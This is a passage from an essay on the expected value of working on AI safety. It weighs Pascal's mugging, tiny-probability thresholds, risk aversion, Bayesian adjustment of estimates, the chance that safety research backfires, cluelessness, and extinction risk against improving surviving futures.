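Christiano estimated a gain of 1/20,000 of the future's value, which is not always a 1 in 20,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. The two are equal only if success gains exactly V. For other kinds of success, the same expected gain requires a different probability:

| What success would achieve | Gain | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Averting a total loss | V | 1 in 20,000 |
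| Averting a takeover that would keep 80% of V | 0.2V | 1 in 4,000 |
| Making a surviving future 1% better | 0.01V | 1 in 200 |
| Averting a future five times as bad as V is good | 6V | 1 in 120,000 |

Someone who wants a reasonable chance of achieving something may therefore prefer work in the third row to work in the first, even if the expected gains are equal.

V is also an average over very different futures, and most of it may come from unlikely ones. In an earlier example, a 5% chance that risk soon falls to a very low level supplied 99% of the gain from reducing present risk. If someone has a 1 in 20,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, the chance that they avert one and that long, safe future follows is only 1 in 400,000. If the chance that people or digital minds settle space is also only one in ten, the chance of securing a vast future falls to 1 in 4 million. A longtermist who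 works on AI mainly for the sake of such a future therefore accepts much longer odds than 1 in 20,000. These extra conditions don't matter to someone who cares mostly about people alive today.

### When a thousand people decide together

The thousand people in Christiano's estimate would together have a 5% chance of averting the catastrophe, and hardly anyone thinks that is too small to act on. But each person's share of that chance is only 1 in 20,000, and if they all ignore chances that small, nobody joins and the 5% chance is lost.

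The ratio of expected values is the same for the individual and the group. Suppose success would save all 8.2 billion people alive today. The individual forgoes saving 1,000 lives through health programmes to save an expected 410,000, and the group forgoes saving a million to save an expected 410 million. Someone who approves of the group's choice but not the individual's must be objecting to the size of the probability, since nothing else has changed.

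An older forum post makes the same kind of estimate for a team of five. It assumes a 10% chance of superintelligence within a century, and that the team's work over their careers raises the chance of solving the safety problem by 0.3 percentage points. This gives the team a 0.03% chance of making the difference, or about 1 in 17,000 per member. These numbers may be far too optimistic, as the post acknowledges, but none of them depends on an astronomical reward.

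A commenter on the coin example made a similar argument. If each of a bajillion payments adds a one-in-a-bajillion chance of heads, making all of them guarantees heads. Refusing every payment because each one does so little would send everyone to hell.

Even if a thousand people pay Pascal's mugger, the chance that he can and will keep his promises is still about 1 in 10 quadrillion, because every reward depends on the same man having magical powers. AI work has a similar limit. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.2%, no group, however large, has more than a 0.2% chance of averting one. So p(doom) does help to answer the charge of Pascal's mugging when many people act together, because it limits their combined chance of success.

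A person choosing a career still controls only their own. If the other 999 people will join anyway, the newcomer's effect is the marginal one, which may be nearer to 1 in 92,000 than to 1 in 20,000. Considering the group's effect is a good reason not to treat that chance as zero, but the group's 5% is not the effect of any one member's decision.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

The simplest way to refuse the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this rule in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, and applies it however large the possible reward. He calls it Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested something similar in 1714. He argues that people who always maximise expected utility will, in some situations, almost certainly end up poor and close to death for no good reason.

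The rule needs a threshold, and any threshold gives different answers depending on how people divide up their actions. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and a year of alignment research gives a 1.1 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe. The full year meets the threshold, but no single week of it does. A $1,000 donation also falls short. If a year's work costs $200,000, the donation provides a chance of about 1 in 180 million, although 200 such donations would pay for the year. The post that proposed the one-in-a-million threshold recognises this problem and suggests that a chance is large enough if it meets the threshold under at least one reasonable way of grouping the actions.

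A rule of ignoring small probabilities also gives bad results when outcomes are divided too finely. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) points out that in some lotteries every outcome is unlikely, yet none should be ignored. In a raffle where each of ten million tickets wins a different valuable prize, the rule, applied strictly, would treat every prize as impossible to win.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, repair the rule by ignoring only the very best and very worst outcomes whose combined probability is below the threshold. They still find the results strange. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, creating 10^80 good lives with a probability just below it is no better than creating one good life with a probability just above it. A chance just above the threshold can also still outweigh any certain benefit if the prize is large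 enough.

Whether the rule supports work on AI risk depends largely on which extremes it excludes. If it excludes improbable extremes in how the world goes, a catastrophe with a 10% probability still counts, and so does even a tiny reduction in that probability. But under this version, it would also be right to pay the stranger who offers to fix God's coin, since heaven and hell are both likely. To avoid this result, the rule has to exclude small chances of making a difference. It may then imply that a thousand people should work on AI risk as a group, but that each of them individually should not.

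### The cost of every alternative

Beckstead and Thomas show that choosing a threshold is only part of the difficulty. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living another day.

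Every trade looks like an improvement, but the whole series looks disastrous. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for comparing such gambles must have at least one of three faults:

- It is reckless, and will give up any certain benefit for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough one.
- It is timid, and will sometimes refuse an arbitrarily large increase in the reward to avoid a tiny fall in its probability.
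- It is inconsistent in its rankings, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

They focus on the costs of recklessness and timidity. The most natural timid theory sets an upper limit on how much value the world can contain. If a great deal of good happened long ago in distant galaxies, the world may already be near that limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would have almost no value. It seems wrong for the importance of helping them to depend on what happened in those galaxies.

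Reckless theories run into problems when rewards are unlimited. They allow a gamble to be better than every one of its possible results, so someone who took it would want to swap whatever they won for another try. If infinite rewards are possible, any chance of one, however small, outweighs every finite good.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. His example is a choice between spending $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly save one life and on research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. When that chance is 1 in 10^100, he feels drawn to the bed nets, but he argues that the theories that favour them have worse implications. Under some of these theories, for instance, a decision today can depend on what happened in ancient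 Egypt.

He also doubts that intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. Jurors in one study were equally likely to convict whether fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 or a 1 in a million chance of being a false match. That is a good reason to distrust both the feeling that 1 in 20,000 is "basically zero" and anyone's claim to know that some chance is 1 in 10^20 rather than 1 in 10^30.

Fanaticism is an awkward basis for AI work in any case, because someone who accepts it should be looking for infinite rewards, and the positronium research might then take priority over alignment.

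Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* shows how easily existential risk can be used to construct a Pascal's mugging without any magic. In a pub, a stranger tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is preparing a plague and that the local brewery makes the only vaccine. The stranger says the brewery needs £2 to pay its electricity bill, so buying the stranger a pint will save humanity. Pascal gives the plague a one in a billion chance of being real, and the rest of the story a one in a million chance if it is. The chance that the whole story is true is therefore one in a quadrillion. With Bostrom's 10^16 future lives at stake, the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity will almost certainly die out later anyway, which reduces the expected gain to a tenth of a life, but that is still good value for £2.

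The stranger warns Pascal that ordinary life is full of such bets. Driving to one shop might cause a collision with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Shopping at the other supports a chain with garish orange packaging, which might one day put a political leader in an aggressive mood. Pascal hopes that these possibilities cancel out, but they are very unlikely to do so exactly. With 10^16 lives at stake, even a one-in-a-quadrillion difference in probability would outweigh any ordinary reason for choosing one shop over the other.

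Balfour's argument is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a huge V to justify a negligible effect. For a person who could otherwise save 1,000 lives, AI work has the higher expected value if its chance of success is above about 1 in 8 million and success would save the 8.2 billion people alive today. If success would save 10^16 lives, the chance only has to be above 1 in 10 trillion. When the chance is between those two figures, the case for AI work depends on the kind of reasoning that Balfour ridicules. Christiano's estimate is about 400 times the higher figure, so he doesn't need that reasoning, although others with lower estimates might.

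### Wanting to be sure of making a difference

Some people would still rather do a little good for certain. Greaves and colleagues describe a donor, Evie, with $1,000 to give. She believes preventing extinction has the higher expected value. But her money would have perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of making the difference, so she funds a health programme instead. Many people would call this ordinary risk aversion, like an investor's preference for a safe return.

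The philosopher Hilary Greaves explained to 80,000 Hours that ordinary risk aversion concerns how well the world goes, and that someone who fears very bad outcomes for the world may have more reason to work on preventing catastrophes. Evie, by contrast, is averse to the risk that she herself achieves nothing.

Greaves and colleagues argue that this attitude conflicts with simply wanting the world to be better. Suppose the world will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Action A adds 10 either way, so the world ends up worth 20 or 10. Action B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails, for a total of 10 or 21. B gives the world better prospects, since it offers equal chances of 21 and 10, while A offers equal chances of 20 and 10. But B has a 50% chance of making no difference, so a person with Evie's attitude may choose A.

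The attitude can also defeat itself when several people share it. Suppose two donors, Rio and Renzo, can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does some slight harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one of them will succeed. If both donors choose risky projects, they are certain to save four lives, the same number as if both chose safe ones, but without the harm. Each would have to accept that the other might be the one who saves all four.

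A person may reasonably want their own life to have mattered. Greaves and colleagues leave open whether that wish is wrong, and claim only that it isn't pure benevolence. *Better difference-making views* suggests ways to reformulate the attitude that avoid some of these problems, such as no longer measuring a difference only against inaction.

### What risk aversion does to the comparison between causes

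Rethink Priorities has studied what several kinds of risk aversion imply for donors. Its report *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* found that campaigns to free egg-laying hens from cages are cost-effective under nearly every reasonable type and level of risk aversion. A companion report compared such campaigns, and bed nets from the Against Malaria Foundation, with twelve hypothetical $100 million projects to reduce existential risk. It counted only benefits to people living in the next 120 to 180 years.

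The hypothetical projects differ in how likely they are to have any effect, how likely that effect is to be good, and how much they lower the risk. The table gives the results for a donor with no risk aversion. Risk reductions are in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and benefits to hens are converted to human terms.

| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance an effect is good | Expected reduction per $1 billion | Healthy years per $1,000 |
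|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.2 | 13 |
| Scenario 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.8 | 88 |
| Scenario 4 | 90% | 90% | 1.6 | 188 |
| Scenario 7 | 90% | 90% | 7.2 | 844 |
| Scenario 9 | 20% | 55% | 6.9 | 806 |
| Bed nets | – | – | – | 19 |
| Cage-free campaigns, low value on hens | – | – | – | 73 |
| Cage-free campaigns, higher value on hens | – | – | – | 1,132 |

Without risk aversion, scenarios 7 and 9 are almost equally good, and both are more than 40 times as cost-effective as bed nets. The report then tried three other attitudes:

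- **Aversion to achieving nothing or doing harm.** This is close to Evie's attitude. Even a slight amount makes every project with a 45% chance of backfiring worse than doing nothing, including scenario 9. Projects whose effects are 90% likely to be good can withstand a small to moderate amount, but most lose their large advantage over bed nets.
- **Aversion to leaving the probability of catastrophe unchanged or raising it.** Here a project counts as a success if it lowers the probability, whether or not it turns out to be decisive. Scenarios 4 and 7 keep a high value. Scenarios 1 and 9 lose value, and at higher levels of aversion they usually become worse than doing nothing.
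- **Aversion to terrible outcomes for the world.** Reducing existential risk becomes more attractive relative to the other causes, although cage-free campaigns still compare well with most of the plausible projects.

The second attitude suits someone who wants to contribute to a group effort and doesn't need to be the one who saves the world. An alignment researcher who is confident of lowering the risk slightly does well by that standard, even with a 1 in 20,000 chance of being decisive.

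The scenarios are illustrations, and the report doesn't estimate which of them describes AI work. A 20% or 90% chance of having some effect is also much easier to imagine for a $100 million programme than for one researcher. But scenarios 7 and 9 have nearly the same expected value, and risk aversion favours scenario 7 mainly because scenario 9 is far more likely to have no effect or to backfire. For a cautious donor, the chance that a project makes things worse can therefore matter as much as the size of its potential benefit.

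## Estimates built on weak evidence, and the chance of doing harm

A first-year university student made one of the most detailed recent estimates of the value of a career in AI safety. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, calculated that a person would have to give about $5.1 million a year to leading health charities to do as much good as one new safety researcher. Nearly six weeks after the April publication, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that Hazem had misstated the most important input, the group's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Hazem had used 0.75%, but the group's 2022 estimate was 25%.

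The formula was:

**value of a career = reduction in risk × people at stake × cost of saving a life**

The last factor converts lives into the donation that would save the same number. Hazem used these inputs:

- The chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.75%, and each doubling of total research cuts it by a twentieth.
- A new graduate has 3.6 years before AI makes the career obsolete. Beginners are less productive, so this counts as 1.7 years of average work, out of 15,000 for the whole field.
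- Only 30% of that work would not have happened anyway.
- About 90 billion people are at stake. This includes future generations, with a discount for the chance that something else kills humanity first.
- Health charities save a life for $4,000.

Hazem's calculator gave a value of $13.6 million, or 3,400 lives, for the career. Multiplying the listed inputs by hand gives about 1,700 lives. In a comment, Hazem gives the cut per doubling as 7% instead of 5%, which would explain part of the gap.

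The result is proportional to the chance of catastrophe, so the wrong figure changed the answer by a factor of 33:

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Yearly donation that would do as much good |
|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | $2.6 million |
| 0.75% (Hazem's figure) | $5.1 million |
| 3% (AI specialists in the same tournament) | $20 million |
| 25% (Samotsvety) | $170 million |

The mistake made safety work look less valuable than Samotsvety's forecast implied, so correcting it strengthens Hazem's conclusion. The Samotsvety member thought the other inputs looked about right. Hazem was less confident, because other numbers could be wrong in the same way, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Several readers had praised the analysis without noticing the error. An answer of $170 million might not have surprised them either, since nobody has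 an independent idea of what the answer should be.

Another estimate from the same month, *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, gives a cautious figure and a best guess. They differ by a factor of about 25,000:

| Input | Cautious | Best guess | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years at stake | 83 billion | 500 billion | 6 |
| Share of them the whole field saves | 0.01% | 2.5% | 250 |
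| Number of researchers | 10,000 | 2,500 | 4 |
| Years each one works | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Life-years saved per year of work | 40 | 1 million | 25,000 |

On the cautious estimate, a year of research saves about one life, slightly fewer than a £3,000 donation would. On the best guess, it does as much good as donating £62.5 million. No single input accounts for the difference. Both estimates measure the field's effect on risk in percentage points. If the effect is instead a relative cut in a 10% risk, both are ten times too high. The author planned a third, deliberately high estimate but left it out because the result was too large for their calculator. It assumed that everyone lives until the heat death of the universe and that the population grows by 2% a year.

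### Pulling an estimate towards a prior

A person who maximises expected value might accept all this and still act on the best guess, reasoning that a rough estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Holden Karnofsky argued against this in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by GiveWell, which he co-founded. He thinks people should combine any estimate with a prior, meaning what they would have believed before seeing it. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the final answer should be to the prior.

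Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell and illustrated it with height. Suppose men average 69 inches tall, with a standard deviation of 3 inches, so about two-thirds of them are within 3 inches of the average. A very bad measuring method, whose errors have a standard deviation of 30 inches, gives a man's height as 100 inches. The best estimate of his true height is 69.3 inches. The measurement is unbiased, but it contains so little information that it should barely change the estimate.

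The correction is especially important for people who compare many options and choose the one that looks best. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that the chosen option usually turns out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose ten projects are all worthless and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. The highest of the ten estimates will then be about 1.5 units on average. If someone chose AI work because it had the highest estimate on a list, part of that estimate is probably luck.

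Projects can differ in value by factors of thousands, so it makes sense to apply the method to powers of ten. Call the typical project 1, and suppose the prior has a standard deviation of one power of ten, so that about two-thirds of projects are worth between 0.1 and 10. Someone then estimates that a project is worth 10,000, or 10^4, with an error whose standard deviation is two powers of ten. The formula weights each number by one divided by its variance, the square of its standard deviation:

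**corrected exponent = (0 × 1 + 4 × ¼) / (1 + ¼) = 0.8**

The corrected median is 10^0.8, or about 6, which is far below 10,000. The project is as likely to be worth more than the median as less, but its expected value is the mean, which is about 53.

The mean is higher because a project that turns out ten times better than the median gains 57 units, while one that turns out ten times worse loses fewer than 6. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* points out that this weakens Karnofsky's conclusion, because averaging the exponents and converting back gives the median, which understates the expected value. If the alternative is a well-tested project known to be worth 30 units, going by the median favours the tested project, but maximising expected value favours the uncertain one.

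That choice relies heavily on unlikely successes. Half of the mean of 53 comes from a 2% chance that the project is worth more than about 440. Anyone uneasy about small chances of huge rewards therefore has a reason to give the mean less weight, although 2% is far higher than the probabilities in a Pascal's mugging.

The size of the correction depends on how reliable the estimate is:

| Error in the estimate of 10,000, in powers of ten | Corrected median | Corrected mean |
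|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,600 | 2,700 |
| 1 | 100 | 380 |
| 2 | 6 | 53 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 21 |
| No estimate at all | 1 | 14 |

The last row shows that the estimate of 10,000 in the main example raised the expected value less than fourfold, because the mean was already 14 before anyone made the estimate.

The prior matters just as much. If its standard deviation is two powers of ten instead of one, the corrected median is 100 and the corrected mean is 20,000, twice the original estimate. Karnofsky didn't think anyone could state the right prior for charities precisely, and preferred to rely on informed intuition. Amodei agreed in a comment that expected value is a reasonable goal but often a misleading method of calculation. Toby Ord replied that people should still maximise expected value, as long as they calculate it correctly, including the prior.

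### How far the correction goes

Karnofsky's own illustrations use ordinary units instead of powers of ten, which shrinks large estimates much more. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of X has an error as large as X, the corrected value is X/(X² + 1). An estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and an estimate of 1,000 to 0.001, so larger claims deserve less weight. This resolves the problem of Pascal's mugger, because raising his offer makes it worth less.

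But a prior this narrow makes things that have happened almost impossible. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* quotes Carl Shulman, who notes that vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. Under a bell curve in ordinary units, the odds of a project being seven standard deviations above the median are one in hundreds of billions. Shulman also turns the prior into a "charity doomsday argument". If humanity has a long future, tracking asteroids was an immensely good use of money. The prior implies that almost nothing can be that good, and therefore that humanity must be doomed, which is an absurd conclusion to draw from the distribution of charities.

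A simpler test is to suppose that an estimate is either right or so wrong that the project achieves nothing. On Christiano's figure, one person saves an expected 410,000 of the people alive today, compared with 1,000 lives through health programmes. Health programmes then do more good only if the chance that his estimate is right is below 1 in 410. Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking, or the possibility that alignment is impossible, could greatly reduce confidence in the estimate without reducing it that far. If the estimate were a thousand times lower, one person would save an expected 410 lives, so health programmes would do more good even if the estimate were certainly right.

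If an estimate already allows for how rare large effects are, correcting it again with a prior counts that rarity twice. Christiano started by presuming that few problems can cost a tenth of the future, so his 10% estimate needs less correction than one that came only from multiplying guesses. He did not make a similar allowance for his claim that one more person could easily contribute a thousandth of the solution.

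The correction is smaller when several independent estimates agree. If four unrelated estimates of 10,000 each have an error of two powers of ten, their average has an error of only one power of ten, which raises the corrected mean from 53 to 380. Estimates of the value of AI work are not independent enough for this. For example, Hazem's 5% cut in risk per doubling comes from the same forum comment as the elasticity of 0.07 to 0.15 used earlier. If that commenter's guess is badly wrong, all the calculations that rely on it are wrong in the same direction.

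### When safety work makes things worse

Even after shrinking an estimate towards a prior, the true effect might be negative. Companies can't easily sell a system that ignores its instructions, so research that makes AI more obedient also makes it more profitable. Training on human feedback, which Christiano helped to develop as a safety method, is now a standard part of turning a language model into a product. Michael Dickens, commenting on Hazem's post, believes that much past safety research was harmful because it made AI easier to commercialise and so sped up its development. He also worries that work on current models crowds out research that would matter more for superintelligence.

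Safety research can also persuade a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Suppose a company releases any system whose risk of catastrophe it estimates to be below 5%. Without safety research, it would estimate the risk at 20% and wait. If research lowers the risk to 4%, the company releases the system, and the world faces a 4% risk that it would have avoided, at least for a while. The outcome is worse if the research removes only the failures that show up in tests, because the company then believes the risk is 4% when it is still 20%.

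Whether such partial progress helps depends on how AI fails. If a slightly better-aligned system does slightly less damage, almost any improvement is useful. If alignment is all or nothing, research that solves most of the problem may achieve little except getting the system released earlier.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying to Hazem, thinks the entire difficulty is making the effect positive. In his view, even worthless research does harm because it takes attention from better work, and researchers who exaggerate their progress encourage false hope.

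If a project has a 60% chance of lowering the risk and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected effect is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, or a fifth of what it would be if the project were certain to help. Christiano's figure of 1 in 20,000 would then become 1 in 100,000. With 55/45 odds, the expected effect falls to a tenth. If the harm would be one and a half times as large as the help, the expected effect at 60/40 odds is zero.

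Two commenters gave odds for adding the chance of harm to the model, though none of these odds come from data. Hazem suggested a rough split of 90% good to 10% harm, which would leave four-fifths of the value if the good and bad effects were the same size. Another commenter cited the default settings for a small AI misalignment project in a Rethink Priorities calculator, which give a 96.4% chance of no effect and a 70% chance that any effect is good. On the same assumption, the 70% figure would leave two-fifths of the value.

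With 60/40 odds, finding out which projects are harmful is worth more than doing a typical project. Someone who could identify the harmful ones in advance and drop them would triple the expected value, from 0.2 to 0.6. Dickens similarly advises people not to start a career in AI safety unless they can explain why past safety work did harm and how they will avoid repeating it. This is hard because there is little agreement on which work was harmful. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* also expects some people's work to be net negative, but adds that "everyone seems to disagree on whose work exactly".

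A rough calculation suggests that the worry about safety research speeding up AI is often overstated. With 1,100 people in the safety field, each day before dangerous AI arrives allows about three person-years of safety research, so a researcher whose year of work brings it eight hours closer cancels out that year's work. If 50,000 people work on making AI more capable, and progress is proportional to their number, each of them brings AI forward by only about ten minutes a year. A safety researcher would therefore have to speed up AI about 45 times as much as an average capabilities researcher to do net harm in this way.

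Most safety researchers surely don't, although someone who invents a method as useful as human feedback might. So most of the harm from acceleration probably comes from a few commercially valuable results. This calculation leaves out the harm from false confidence, which can arise without a commercial breakthrough.

Companies also have strong reasons to make their products reliable, whether or not people worried about extinction help them. If an outside researcher solves a problem that a company would have solved a month later, both the harm and the benefit are small. People doing work that companies would not otherwise do have the most need to consider whether its overall effect is good or bad.

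Several kinds of work seem less exposed to these problems:

- Theory that applies only to much more powerful systems gives companies little to sell today, which is why Dickens prefers it. It could still do harm later if it supplied the missing step for a powerful system that was almost safe.
- Tests that reveal dangerous behaviour give a company reasons to wait. They are risky when a company treats a pass as proof of safety.
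- Methods for checking research done by AI systems reduce false confidence directly.
- Rules that slow development, such as a waiting period, cannot speed it up by making products better. Their possible harms are different, such as moving development to less careful countries.

A research programme may be harder to stop than to start once hundreds of people earn their living from it, especially if outsiders can't judge whether the work is useful. Some people assume the opposite when they argue for continuing even though it is unclear whether the work does more good than harm.

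### Cluelessness

A 60/40 split is still a precise belief. The philosopher Hilary Greaves asked in 2016 what people should do when they cannot honestly state one. Almost any action has effects that nobody can foresee. Helping a stranger across the road delays them by a minute, which may change when they conceive a child and therefore which child they have. That child, or one of its descendants, might become a dictator or cure a disease. Greaves thinks this kind of cluelessness is harmless, because we have no more reason to expect a dictator if we help than if we don't, so the two possibilities cancel.

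She considers a second kind, complex cluelessness, much more serious. It arises when there are reasons to expect good long-term effects, different reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria changes the size of future populations, which might help or harm later generations. Safety research makes AI safer but also more profitable. Nobody has grounds for assuming that such opposing reasons cancel exactly.

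One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose the evidence allows any probability between 40% and 70% that a safety project helps, and that help and harm would be equally large. The project is then worth anything from −20% to +40% of the original estimate. If the evidence does not favour any point in that range, it does not show whether the project is better than doing nothing.

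A different response is that distant effects hardly matter because they fade. Christian Tarsney models this in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*. He imagines someone who makes it slightly more likely that an intelligent civilisation exists in the future. Later events can cancel this influence. Another catastrophe might destroy the civilisation anyway, or, in a world where humanity died out, another species might take its place. If such events happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that the influence lasts t years is e^(−rt). When every year of civilisation has the same value v and the action raises its probability by p, the total is:

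**expected gain = p × v / r**

At a rate of 1% per year, the influence has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a millennium. The gain is then worth only p times a hundred years of civilisation. At 0.01% per year, it is worth p times 10,000 years. If civilisation spreads through space and its value grows with the cube of time, the gain is proportional to 1/r⁴, where r is the annual rate, so a rate ten times lower makes the gain 10,000 times larger.

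As with the time of perils, an unlikely scenario can supply much of the gain. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the rate is 1% per year and a 1% chance that it is 0.01%. If value stays constant, the influence is worth 199 years on average, and about half of that comes from the less likely rate. If value grows cubically, nearly all of it does. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism holds up if people simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the future it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. AI could make a low rate more believable if it allowed institutions to last for millions of years.

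In Tarsney's model, influence fades towards zero but never reverses. The model therefore addresses the worry that long-term effects will wash out, but not uncertainty about whether those effects are good or bad.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) takes cluelessness furthest, arguing in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that people who want to do the most good for everyone cannot compare the expected value of any two strategies. They can imagine many outcomes only vaguely and have never thought of others at all, which DiGiovanni calls "unawareness". For example, "a misaligned AI takes over" covers futures that differ enormously in value, as the estimates of what an unaligned AI's future might be worth have shown.

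DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, breaks the argument into three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, people need some reason to expect that its total consequences are better.
2. If they understand the consequences too vaguely, they have no such reason. The difference in expected value is then a range that includes zero, and choosing a point within it would be arbitrary.
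3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of every action is that vague.

It follows that impartial concern for all beings gives no reason to prefer AI safety work to malaria prevention, or either of them to doing nothing. DiGiovanni allows that people could still have other reasons to act, such as reasons to be honest or compassionate.

MacAskill replies that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so people should act on the effects they can estimate. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall is no evidence that they balance exactly. DiGiovanni adds that each newly discovered consideration should change what people expect from those still undiscovered, which would upset any balance they had assumed. One commenter sees this as good news, because people can correct for a bias once they have evidence of it. DiGiovanni responds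 that the evidence suggests several different corrections, with no clear way to combine them.

Other critics point out that forecasters do better than chance on difficult political questions, despite also having incomplete information. If their guesses about the far future are even slightly better than chance, that might be enough to act on. But political forecasters find out within months or years whether they were right. Nobody has received such feedback about the far future, and DiGiovanni notes that people trying to do the most good have repeatedly discovered considerations that made a seemingly good plan look harmful.

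The argument may also prove too much. People choose jobs and raise children without foreseeing most of the consequences, and hardly anyone thinks these choices are arbitrary. DiGiovanni answers that cluelessness arises only when a comparison depends on arbitrary ways of filling in the details, and that people understand everyday choices well enough to avoid this. This standard is reasonable, but it doesn't show that every decision about the long-term future fails it. An attempt to start a nuclear war and an attempt to prevent one both have unknown effects over billions of years. Someone who finds it obvious that the second is better for the world has a reason to doubt the third premise, even if they can't say exactly where the argument goes wrong. DiGiovanni would reply that intuition can't be trusted on that scale.

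Cluelessness is a much smaller problem when the case counts only people alive today. A longtermist who wants to prevent an AI takeover has to consider whether people, an AI or aliens would make the best use of distant galaxies. Someone concerned with the present population mainly has to ask whether the work reduces the chance that AI kills people in the next few decades. That question is still hard, but everybody understands the outcome, and researchers can study some of the ways their work might backfire.

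DiGiovanni accepts that people who set aside the effects they are clueless about should arguably prioritise near-term causes. If advanced AI is only years away, preventing an AI catastrophe is a near-term cause. Its comparison with malaria prevention would then depend on how many living people each saves, and on the earlier figures either could save more.

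## Preventing catastrophe compared with improving the futures that survive

A longtermist who accepts the whole case for reducing AI risk over preventing malaria might still do more good by putting the same effort into improving the future humanity will have if it survives. Even without a catastrophe, that future may be far worse than it could have been.

In EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), users argued about whether extra work should go to reducing the chance of extinction or to raising the value of futures in which humanity survives. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, thinks that longtermists have since moved towards AI risks other than extinction. This may be because alignment looks more promising than it did and people worry more about how the United States is governed. But Hutchinson also finds sociological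 explanations plausible, and so is unsure how much weight to give the change.

### Maxipok and the assumption behind it

Bostrom's maxipok rule, to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, does not distinguish between surviving futures. That is reasonable if they are all worth about the same. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, any future after a catastrophe is worth between 0 and 2, and every other future is worth between 95 and 100. Avoiding a catastrophe then gains at least 93, while improving a surviving future gains at most 5. But if surviving futures can be worth anything from 2 to 100, raising the value of one from 20 to 60 does as much good as preventing a catastrophe that would reduce another from 40 to 0.

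In *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, January 2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi use the name Dichotomy for the assumption that futures fall into two clusters, one nearly worthless and one very good, and that nothing people do can move the future outside them. Bostrom himself wrote that existential risk would be a less useful concept if likely futures varied continuously in value.

To show how maxipok can go wrong, MacAskill and Assadi split the gain from an action into two parts:

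**gain = change in chance of survival × old value of surviving + new chance of survival × change in that value**

"Survival" here means avoiding an existential catastrophe. In the paper's example, terrorists may soon have weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make all later civilisation 5% less valuable. In the formula, the first part is a gain of 1% of a surviving future's value and the second is a loss of 5%. The world government therefore does more harm than good, yet someone following maxipok would choose it.

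There are several ways to defend Dichotomy. Bostrom suggested that sufficiently good civilisations might all approach the best possible path over time. MacAskill and Assadi give the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid any argument that could change their mind. An economist could answer that people eventually tire of luxuries, so the extremely rich will spend nearly everything on moral causes. But the rich could have the wrong moral views and, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to a favourite god.

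Another defence is that goodness has an upper limit. A hundred billion free and happy people on an unspoiled Earth might have most of what makes a future good. Few people would trade that for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. However, suffering seems to have no such limit, since ten times as many miserable lives seem about ten times as bad. Terrible futures would then differ enormously in how bad they are, so making one less terrible could be extremely valuable. With about 10^22 star systems within reach, even a tiny chance that someone fills them with suffering could outweigh the value of a happy Earth.

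Dichotomy might also be true because the best use of resources is vastly better than almost any other. If one kind of mind gets a thousand times as much well-being per unit of energy as a typical mind, a civilisation either creates such minds or achieves very little by comparison. The evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of people said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests pleasure does too.

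MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this last claim, but they argue that even if true, it would not establish Dichotomy, because different groups may divide up space. If the group that makes the best use of resources controls 30% of the stars, the future is worth about 30% of its maximum. This is a good objection if there are only a few groups. If thousands divided the stars, their differences might average out, and the future's total value could be much the same whatever anyone did beforehand.

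### Surviving and flourishing

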